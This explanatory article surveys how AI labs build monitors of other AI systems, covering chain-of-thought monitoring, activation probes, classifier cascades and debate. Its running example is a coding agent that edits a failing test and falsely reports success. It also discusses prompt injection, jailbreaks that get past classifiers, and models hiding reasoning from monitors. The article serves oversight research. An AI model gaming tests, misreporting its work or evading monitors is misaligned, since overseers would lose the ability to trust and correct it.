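# AI systems that monitor other AI systems: how research labs build them and how well they work

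## What it means for one AI system to monitor another

An AI monitor is an AI system that examines the behaviour of another AI system, called the watched model, and flags, scores or blocks that behaviour. Companies that build large language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run monitors on both the products they sell and models that only their staff can use. Much of this work aims to catch misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what the developer or the user intends, such as deception or an unauthorised action.

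The most closely watched systems are agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser. A chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent can itself delete files, send data out of a company or change software that other people rely on. It may also take hundreds of steps before anyone checks its work. Whether a monitor can oversee an agent effectively, and continue to do so as the agent becomes more capable, depends first on what the monitor can see.

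### What a monitor can read

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a function that converts dates between time zones, and tells it that the job is finished when the project's automatic tests pass. The agent works in a loop. Its model writes some reasoning and issues a command, such as one to open a file, and the software around the model runs the command and returns the result as text. The model then reasons about the result and issues the next command. After forty rounds, every test passes except one, which covers an obscure daylight-saving rule. The agent can't fix the function, so it opens the test file, changes the expected answer to match what the faulty function returns, runs the tests again and reports success. When a model learns this kind of trick in training, researchers call it reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead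 of doing the task.

An action-only monitor sees the agent's actions and outputs, meaning its commands, file changes and closing message. Here it sees an edit to a test file. Programmers often edit tests for good reasons, because tests contain mistakes. To be sure that this edit was a cheat, the monitor would have to work out the daylight-saving rule itself.

A reasoning-only monitor sees the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers or acts. If the model wrote, just before the edit, that it could not find the bug and would change the test to match the code, the monitor can detect the misbehavior without any knowledge of time zones. Models often state such plans openly. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives "Let's hack" as an example of what they write when they plan to subvert a task. A full-context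 monitor sees both the reasoning and the actions and can check one against the other.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes, gives two reasons why a model would write its plan down. The first is that some tasks require it. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token (a word or piece of a word) upward through a stack of layers. What an upper layer computes can reach a lower layer only if the model writes a token and then processes it, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. The second reason is that models tend to think out loud even on tasks where they could manage without it. During training, developers reward a reasoning model mainly for its final result and do not directly grade the reasoning, so the reasoning can contain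 things, such as an intent to misbehave, that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can still miss misbehavior. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may write down only the reasoning that looks harmless, and that some dangerous acts need hardly any reasoning. Changing one expected value in a test file is arguably one of them.

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally for every token it processes, whether or not the model writes anything revealing. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. In early work on models with deliberately planted bad behaviour, Anthropic reasoned that a deceptive model may find it very hard to avoid "thinking" about deception. If so, a probe could detect the deception without relying on what the model writes. Probes need little enough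 compute to run all the time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors of this type that run at every token a model produces. However, a probe returns a score without an explanation. If it fired at the moment of the test edit, a person or another monitor would still have to read the transcript to find out why.

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can infer a model's misbehaviour from what it can observe of the model. This varies between models. An agent that writes out its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats in the same way without stating its intention.

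### Hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers describe a monitor's accuracy with a few standard figures. Recall is the share of real misbehaviour that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are real misbehaviour, and it depends on the other two and on how common misbehaviour is to begin with. Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and p for the share of cases in which the agent really misbehaves. Then

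precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Precision depends heavily on p, as a hypothetical example shows. A company runs 100,000 agent sessions in a week, and the agent misbehaves in 100 of them. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless sessions, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to nearly a half, although the monitor would catch no more misbehaviour. If better training instead reduced the bad sessions from 100 to 10, and the monitor kept its false-positive rate of 1%, its precision would fall below 1% and reviewers would see almost only false alarms.

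Many monitors return a score, and whoever runs them picks the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises both recall and the false-positive rate, and the sensible choice depends on what happens after a flag. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sets the probes in the first layer of its monitoring system to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms; later layers can look more closely. For its automatic code reviewer, OpenAI instead favoured precision over recall so that developers would keep trusting the comments, according to ZenML (2025), a software vendor that summarised the project. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with a high false-positive rate is useful when the agent can easily try a step again, because a wrong flag leads only to a second attempt.

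### Before the step or after it

A blocking monitor checks a step before it takes effect. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex runs commands inside a sandbox, a set of limits on which files and networks a program may touch. Actions within those limits run unchecked. A step that would cross them used to wait for the user's permission, but in the new mode a separate agent approves or denies it. The triggers for review include network requests that the sandbox has blocked, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to a new website, according to OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that the reviewer should refuse actions such as sending passwords to untrusted destinations, probing for credentials or destroying data beyond recovery.

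In an illustrative snapshot from inside the company, an agent took 10,000 actions, of which 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, who was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720. These counts are good evidence that the reviewer is convenient but poor evidence that it is safe, because they don't show how many of the approved actions were harmful or how many of the denials were mistakes. Neither recall nor precision can be calculated without that information. Some actions also skip review entirely. If the time-zone agent tried to download a time-zone database, the reviewer would examine the request, but the agent's edit to the test file would go through unreviewed because the file is inside the project folder.

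Checking every step would close that gap, but each check takes time, and each wrong refusal holds up legitimate work. Trębacz and colleagues argue that these interruptions are themselves a danger, because users who tire of approving harmless requests switch to a mode in which the environment enforces no rules.

After-the-fact monitoring reviews what an agent did without intervening while it works. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system that examines the tool use and reasoning of OpenAI's internal coding agents after each session and passes suspicious cases to people. Because the monitor has the whole session, it can connect an edit in round forty with the failures that led up to it, but the programmer may have shipped the code by then. The review also depends on a reliable record. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training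 AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for agent transcripts so that nobody can alter them later.

Some arrangements fall in between. Under rules announced in August 2026, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they cannot, they are to pause the activity. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central switch that can then cut off a job's output in at most 35 seconds. This process might catch damage that takes an hour to unfold, but it would be too slow for damage that takes a minute.

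### Suspecting the person or suspecting the model

Monitors for misuse look for people who want to do harm with a model, such as someone who asks for help breaking into a hospital's network. A model that helps is doing as it was told, so the developer acts on the user, by refusing the request, tightening access or closing the account. Monitors for misalignment look for improper conduct by the model itself. The programmer with the time-zone bug asked for nothing improper, so in that case the developer can halt the run, withdraw a permission or change the model's training. OpenAI's safety document for its GPT-5.4 Thinking model treats the two problems separately. It lists a conversation monitor and "actor level enforcement" among its cybersecurity safeguards and covers the misalignment risks of internal deployment under a different heading.

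Prompt injection can cause harm without a malicious user or a scheming agent. A third party plants instructions in a web page that the agent visits, and the agent follows them, for example by transferring the user's money. Monitoring can help here too. Korbak and colleagues cite a chain of thought in which a model wrote that it was transferring money because of instructions on the website.

### Why the labs turned to AI monitors

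People used to do most of this checking, but they cannot keep pace with agents. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. Trębacz (2025) reported in a talk on the same work that a model now reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) at OpenAI. According to ZenML, the reviewer also handles more than 100,000 pull requests a day outside the company. At ten minutes each, reviewing those would occupy some 2,000 people full time.

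Human review is limited by skill as well as speed. OpenAI called it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code "written by a superior programmer". More reviewers would make up for a shortage of hours, but they would not help if none of them could judge the work. An AI monitor does not obviously solve the skill problem, because it has to be able to judge the work too. Trębacz notes that OpenAI's reviewer and the agent whose code it checks are the same Codex model, which gives them equal skill but may also give them the same blind spots. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

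The idea predates agents. Online platforms used classifiers to find spam and abuse in users' posts well before chatbots were common, and AI companies later placed similar filters around their models. Monitoring during training also had a forerunner in reinforcement learning, which strengthens or weakens a model's behaviour according to a reward score. To turn language models into assistants, developers asked people to compare pairs of answers, trained a second model (the reward model) on those comparisons, and used it to score far more answers than people could have read. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaced the human comparisons about harmfulness with a model's judgments, based on a written list of principles.

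OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment programme made AI supervision of AI an explicit research goal. Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, argued that existing alignment techniques relied on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people would not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts that they wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" to take over the work. The wider field calls this scalable oversight, a term for methods meant to let people or weaker models supervise more capable systems. The team has since collapsed, but a more modest version of its idea went into use. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using language models to monitor chains of thought and spot attempted misuse before coding agents took off in late 2025.

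### Monitoring among other safeguards

No company relies on monitors alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups the company's protections into four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. For the time-zone agent, alignment training should make it less likely to rewrite the test. A sandbox keeps it off the network and out of other people's files. A blocking safeguard stops a particular forbidden step, and monitoring is meant to detect what got past the other layers. A reviewer such as Auto-review would fit under either blocking safeguards or monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the monitoring layer into activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, with people responding at the end.

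How much a developer relies on each layer of protection changes over a model's life. During training the developer knows least about how the model will behave, so OpenAI relies on sandboxing and monitoring and gives its frontier models no live internet access. That much isolation would later prevent employees from using the model for practical work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November document, says that staff can then let the model reach more of the internet, the company's chat system, its code and its internal infrastructure, and that OpenAI depends more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring at that stage.

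Each layer is needed because the others have weaknesses. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that an agent can do harm while staying within its limits, because a file it is allowed to change can cause damage later when another program uses it. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and it now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. Alignment training makes misbehaviour less likely, but the developer needs to find out whether it worked, and monitors provide some of the evidence.

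Layers of protection work best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful attempt in ten and a sandbox lets one in twenty through. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 200 gets past both. But a model skilled enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be better at looking harmless to the monitor. The two failures would then tend to occur on the same attempts, and the true figure could be much closer to one in twenty.

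## How monitors are built and trained

Developers build AI monitors in four main ways. They prompt a general language model with a written policy, train a classifier on labelled examples, fit a probe to the monitored model's activations, or train a model to criticise another model's work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published systems that combine two of these methods. Most of the published detail concerns misuse, so most accuracy figures measure how well a monitor catches people seeking harmful answers from a chatbot. Developers can use the same methods to build monitors for misaligned agents, but those figures don't measure how accurate such monitors would be.

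### A general model with a written policy

The simplest monitor is an existing language model with a careful prompt. The developer writes a policy that defines the misbehaviour, adds a transcript of the agent's session and asks for a suspicion score, such as a number from 0 to 100. For the time-zone agent, the policy might forbid changing a test to make faulty code pass, but allow correcting a test whose expected answer was wrong, as long as the agent tells the user. The monitor reads all forty rounds, compares the edit with the policy and returns its score. If the score is above a cut-off, the software sends the session to a reviewer.

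This approach needs no training data, and the developer can change the rules by editing the text. However, general models are not especially good at applying rules they have only just read, so OpenAI trained some models for that job. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each takes a policy and a piece of content, and returns a verdict with the reasoning behind it. A developer can still revise the policy without retraining the model, whereas a conventional classifier has to infer the rule from thousands of examples that people labelled under it. The two models are public versions of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its judgments on labelling tasks matched those of human experts.

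OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not break the rules, and a few short borderline examples. It suggests 400 to 600 tokens, although the models can give reasonable answers with policies of about 10,000. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", which make false positives more likely, and notes that each extra policy in the prompt slightly lowers accuracy. The model can answer with just a 0 or 1, or it can name the broken rule and explain the decision. In one sample format, the model gives its confidence as a word such as "high". A developer who wants an adjustable cut-off for raising an alarm would have to ask for a number instead, or run the monitor several times on the same input and count the alarms.

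In tests for its *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from. GPT-5 Thinking, a bigger general-purpose model, scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. The strict marking partly explains the low scores. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 59% of the time. The special training clearly helped on this test, but on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries, GPT-5 Thinking did slightly better than both gpt-oss-safeguard models. None of these classification tests used agent transcripts.

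OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some recent launches. To reduce this, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find content that deserves a closer look. In some cases, Safety Reasoner gives its verdict after the user has received the answer.

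OpenAI warns that the written reasoning can contain invented content, including wording that does not reflect the policy, so a persuasive explanation doesn't prove that the verdict is correct. The gpt-oss-safeguard models also tended to do worse than their parent models at following an operator's instructions when a user's message contradicted them. OpenAI measured this in ordinary chat, but the weakness is worrying in a monitor because much of the text a monitor reads comes from the model it is watching.

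### Classifiers trained on generated examples

Training builds a rule into a classifier's weights, so the classifier does not have to work through a policy for each case. But training requires examples, and real requests for help with, say, chemical weapons are rare. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic solved this problem by generating examples from written rules.

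The team began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. One list for chemistry restricts the purification of controlled chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. The permitted half is needed to limit how often the finished classifier blocks innocent questions. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers in every category, and another model removed any answers in which the first had refused by accident. The team multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They also had a model invent new jailbreaks and added a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

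Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on this data. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads the answer as the guarded model writes it. At every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. To set the thresholds, the team tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On one set of real multi-turn conversations, for example, the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the false-positive rate.

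Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that extracts detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, no reported jailbreak had produced answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. One report seemed to meet this standard because a fault in the deployment had let some text through after the classifier flagged it.

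The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product. An improved version, built to block information on chemical weapons, refused only an extra 0.38% of conversations (about 19 in a sample of 5,000) and used 23.7% more compute. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. However, the human attackers had worked on the prototype, so the best evidence of robustness comes from a system that refused too much traffic to be used.

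The first generation did not remain unbroken. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug-bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then attacked a system of the same design and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, which they define as attacks that get substantial answers to more than five of the eight target questions. They concluded that it was a mistake to judge prompts and answers separately, and built an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the prompt. This worked better but cost more, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it, and finally replaced that one with an activation probe. The results for all four designs were:

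| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

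The reduction in compute is large and convincing. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. Part of the reduction comes from newer underlying models and better engineering, and the updated classifier alone cut the second stage's compute by a factor of three.

The final design refuses about a third less traffic than the old one. Cunningham and colleagues measured refusal rates of 0.073% for the old design and 0.05% for the final one. Anthropic describes an 87% drop because it compares the final rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 study. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

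The evidence on robustness is weaker because the final design's result rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. If that design had been exactly as vulnerable as the first, the same number of attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The team also changed the bounties and target questions partway through the series. Participants found no universal jailbreak against either two-stage design, but experts working outside the bounty programme found some against the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

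### Activation probes

Each layer of the watched model produces a list of several thousand activations for every token. Write h for that list, w for a list of weights of the same length and b for a constant. The probe's estimate that the text is harmful is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

To compute w·h, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. It then adds b to get z, and the function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a number p between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only three activations, with w = (2, 1, −1) and b = −3. A token with activations (0.5, 1.2, 0.2) gives z = −1 and p = 0.27, while one with activations (2, 1.5, 0.5) gives z = 2 and p = 0.88.

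To find w, the developer runs labelled texts through the model and saves the activations. The label y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. The usual measure of error is −log(p) for harmful texts and −log(1 − p) for harmless ones, so a confident mistake produces a much larger error than an uncertain one. Training reduces the error by adjusting w in small steps, and leaves the monitored model unchanged. Each example changes w in proportion to (y − p)h. A harmful text that scored 0.27 changes w in proportion to 0.73h, while one that scored 0.99 barely changes it.

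Probes add very little computation, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The monitor scores every token in a text, and the developer has to combine those scores into one. Averaging them can hide a short harmful passage. If a text of 100,000 tokens contains a 50-token harmful passage in which every token scores 8, and all the other tokens score −2, the average is −1.995, almost the same as for a harmless text. Taking the highest single score would catch the passage, but one stray high score in a harmless text would also raise an alarm. A compromise is to average over a short moving window and take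 the highest window average. With a window of ten tokens, a lone score of 8 averages out to −1, while the harmful passage fills whole windows and still reaches 8. An attention probe instead learns a second set of weights that determine how much each token counts.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared such methods at Google DeepMind. Their probes read the activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and tried to detect prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts only, then tested them on a range of material that included prompts of up to about a million tokens. The choice of method made an enormous difference on the long prompts:

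| How the probe combines scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of an exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its misses to 1.3%, with a similar rate of false alarms, but took 22 times as much compute. The windowed probe achieved most of that reduction without the extra compute, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their later experiments. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. The best design it found performed about as well as the windowed probe. When they used AlphaEvolve to generate difficult test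 prompts, it sometimes found prompts that crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success, and they had to correct the scoring.

Across all the tests, the windowed probe had a weighted error of 2.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the prompts and told what to look for, had an error of 2.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.2%. The probe was nearly as accurate as a full language model by this measure, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, a monitor can miss many attacks and still have a low weighted error, because the measure treats a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss. The probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21% of these attacks, respectively.

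Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor, and that wide error bars make it hard to recommend a single design. They also tested the probes only on users' inputs, not on the model's outputs, which is a serious gap for detecting misalignment. The programmer's request to fix the time-zone function was harmless, so a monitor that read only user inputs would have had nothing to detect.

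Anthropic's probe scores the model's answer as it is being written, which complicates the training. People or models label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same innocent paragraph. With ordinary training, the harmful exchange would push the score for that paragraph up and the harmless one would push it down, so the probe would end up giving an intermediate score to plainly innocent text.

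Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving tokens with higher scores more weight in training. They average the probe's score, z, over the latest 16 tokens, then weight each token's error in proportion to e^z, so a token with z = 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with z = −4. In a harmful exchange, the probe can score the innocent opening as harmless with almost no penalty if it gives the harmful part a high score. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight and is penalized heavily.

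On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the finished probe let through roughly 1.4% and almost matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. The probe worked best when it read every layer of the model it monitored, and got worse as the team removed layers from its input. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifier.

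### Critics that look for errors

A critic is a model trained to explain what is wrong with a piece of work. A reviewer can use a classifier's score to choose which session to open. A critic's comment also shows the reviewer where to look, for example by noting that the agent changed the expected answer in line 212. This is especially useful when the work is long or difficult enough that a person might miss the fault.

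The best-known early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI introduced in June 2024 to critique code written by ChatGPT. To create training data, OpenAI asked human trainers to insert bugs into this code and write comments as if they had just discovered them. Inserting bugs ensured that each of these code samples had at least one known flaw that a good critique should mention. The trainers then ranked competing critiques, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write the kind they preferred.

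Trainers preferred CriticGPT's comments to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases where the bugs had occurred naturally, but CriticGPT also reported some bugs that did not exist. A critic that lists more suspected problems tends to find more real ones but also report more false ones, the same trade-off that a classifier's cut-off controls. People who worked with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone and wrote more thorough reviews than people working unaided. OpenAI had trained CriticGPT mostly on short answers with errors that a reviewer could point to in one place, but an agent's mistake may be spread across many files.

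OpenAI's automatic code reviewer is a practical successor that checks complete code changes instead of short answers. Developers can also use a critic's verdict as a reward when they train the watched model, but the model may then learn to get good verdicts without doing better work.

### Thresholds and cascades

A second monitor can filter out many of the false alarms that arise when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company runs 10 million sessions, 100 of them harmful. A single monitor with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would catch 95 of the harmful sessions but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags would be correct. At ten minutes per flag, reviewers would need nearly 1,700 hours to check them all.

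A cascade sends the flagged cases to a second, more careful monitor. Suppose this one has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags about 86 of the 95 harmful sessions that reach it and about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms. Precision rises to about 46%, and reviewers need only 31 hours, but the company now misses 14 harmful sessions instead of 5. Because the second monitor reads only about one session in a thousand, it could cost a thousand times as much per session as the first and only double the total bill.

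The company could catch some of those missed sessions by lowering the first monitor's cut-off, since a false alarm at that stage bothers nobody. Suppose this raised the first monitor's recall to 99% and its false-positive rate to 5%. The second monitor would then flag 89 harmful sessions, only three more than before, but it would also pass on about 5,000 false alarms. Precision would fall below 2%.

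These figures assume that the two monitors make independent errors. But the harmless sessions that the first monitor flags are probably unusual, such as an engineer testing the security of her own network, and the second monitor may well flag them too. If it flagged 10% of them instead of 1%, reviewers would face 1,000 false alarms and precision would drop to about 8%. Shared misses matter more when two monitors run side by side and either can raise an alarm, because each is meant to catch what the other misses. In a cascade, a case that the first monitor misses never reaches the second.

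Monitors that work in different ways should share fewer errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with text classifiers that had learned from similar data. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and adding the probe improved robustness more than adding a second classifier did. The probe and the classifier were still correlated, so multiplying their error rates would underestimate how often both are wrong.

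Anthropic's cascade also uses that difference. The probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to the classifier. The final score for those is a weighted average of the probe's z (55%) and the classifier's (45%), so a high z from one can make up for a lower z from the other. For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those the probe had escalated. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate cannot have been much above 0.05%. The flag rate does not measure how many harmful queries the system missed.

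Kramár and colleagues use two cut-offs for the probe's score. The system passes prompts that score below the lower one, immediately flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model. The combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, although the error bars overlapped, and cost roughly a fiftieth as much. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model made the results worse, which suggests that the probe's most confident classifications were more reliable than the language model's.

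The two companies also chose their thresholds differently. In 2025, Anthropic fixed the false-positive rate it would tolerate and caught as much as it could within that limit. Google DeepMind assigned a penalty to each kind of error and chose the threshold that minimised the total. The penalty was 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging a harmless question about cybersecurity. These penalties partly reflect a judgment about how rare attacks are. A company that expected more attacks, or more damage from each one, would want a lower threshold.

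### Where the labels come from

Every trained monitor needs examples of the behaviour it should catch, and a company with 100 harmful sessions in 10 million cannot find many by reading transcripts at random. Google DeepMind had cybersecurity experts write and label short attack prompts, along with harmless questions that resembled them. It then used language models to generate longer, more elaborate versions. Rewriting can make a harmful prompt harmless, so another model checked that the disguised attacks still produced harmful answers.

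Developers can also copy labels from a stronger monitor. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the scores of a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than the one behind their production classifier. Labels generated directly from the constitution worked about as well. Copying labels takes little effort, but the new monitor is likely to miss the same attacks as the old one. Classifiers trained on generated examples have a similar weakness, because they learn from attacks written by a language model, which may differ from real ones. Testing on attacks by human red-teamers is a partial check, and Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts were not in the training data.

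Labels for misalignment are harder to obtain because a company can list the chemistry questions it wants to block, but may not know in advance how its next agent will misbehave. One solution is to cause the misbehaviour deliberately, so that the label is certain. OpenAI's trainers planted bugs for CriticGPT, and Anthropic trained models with hidden bad behaviour and tested probes on them. However, a model deliberately trained to behave badly may have different activations, and write different reasoning, from one that developed the same behaviour by itself. Confirmed cases from real use avoid that problem, but they include only what earlier monitors or users noticed.

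The same shortage makes it hard to measure recall once a monitor is running. In the example of 10 million sessions, the company would know about the 86 harmful sessions its cascade caught but not the 14 it missed. If staff read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions, they would have only about a 1.4% chance of finding any of the 14.

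## What theory says about overseeing a more capable system

A monitor can flag only misbehaviour it can recognise. If the model it watches is much more capable, that model's work may contain faults the monitor could never find unaided, and nobody could label examples of those faults to train a better monitor. Theorists have tried to work out when a weaker overseer can still succeed. Their results all depend on assumptions about the models, the tasks or the people involved, and most of the disagreement is about whether those assumptions would hold in practice.

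### Debate

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. When even checking is too hard, a second AI system could help by pointing out the faults. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a zero-sum game for training models. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which agent gave the most useful true information.

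Suppose the time-zone agent, Alice, reports that it has fixed the function. Its opponent, Bob, replies that Alice changed the expected answer in a test. Alice says the old answer was wrong. Bob says the old answer was right on a specific date, and Alice denies it. The judge can look up that date in an official time-zone table and settle the dispute without reading any code.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each agent does best by telling the truth, and training copies of a model against each other should make them more honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical and say it might be true in some settings and false in others.

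A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion). The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and after 40 rounds they are arguing about one number. The judge only has to check the addition in each round and test whether that last number is prime.

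Irving and colleagues made the idea precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By checking proposed solutions directly, such a judge can settle the problems in a class called NP. With a debate, it can settle any question q for which the answer is yes exactly when

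∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts her case. If the number of turns can grow polynomially, these questions make up PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of points in the debate that the judge needs to examine grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so the judge's share of the work can be very small.

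These theorems assume perfect play, and Irving and colleagues call them analogies. They also doubt whether people would make good enough judges, since people tend to accept arguments that match their existing beliefs. An AI judge may do no better, given the finding in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

### Arguments that neither side can check

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half Alice has miscounted, because the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, which real models lack. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments from 2020 with human debaters and judges. They changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and shifting definitions, but could not fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often present a long argument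 that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the error.

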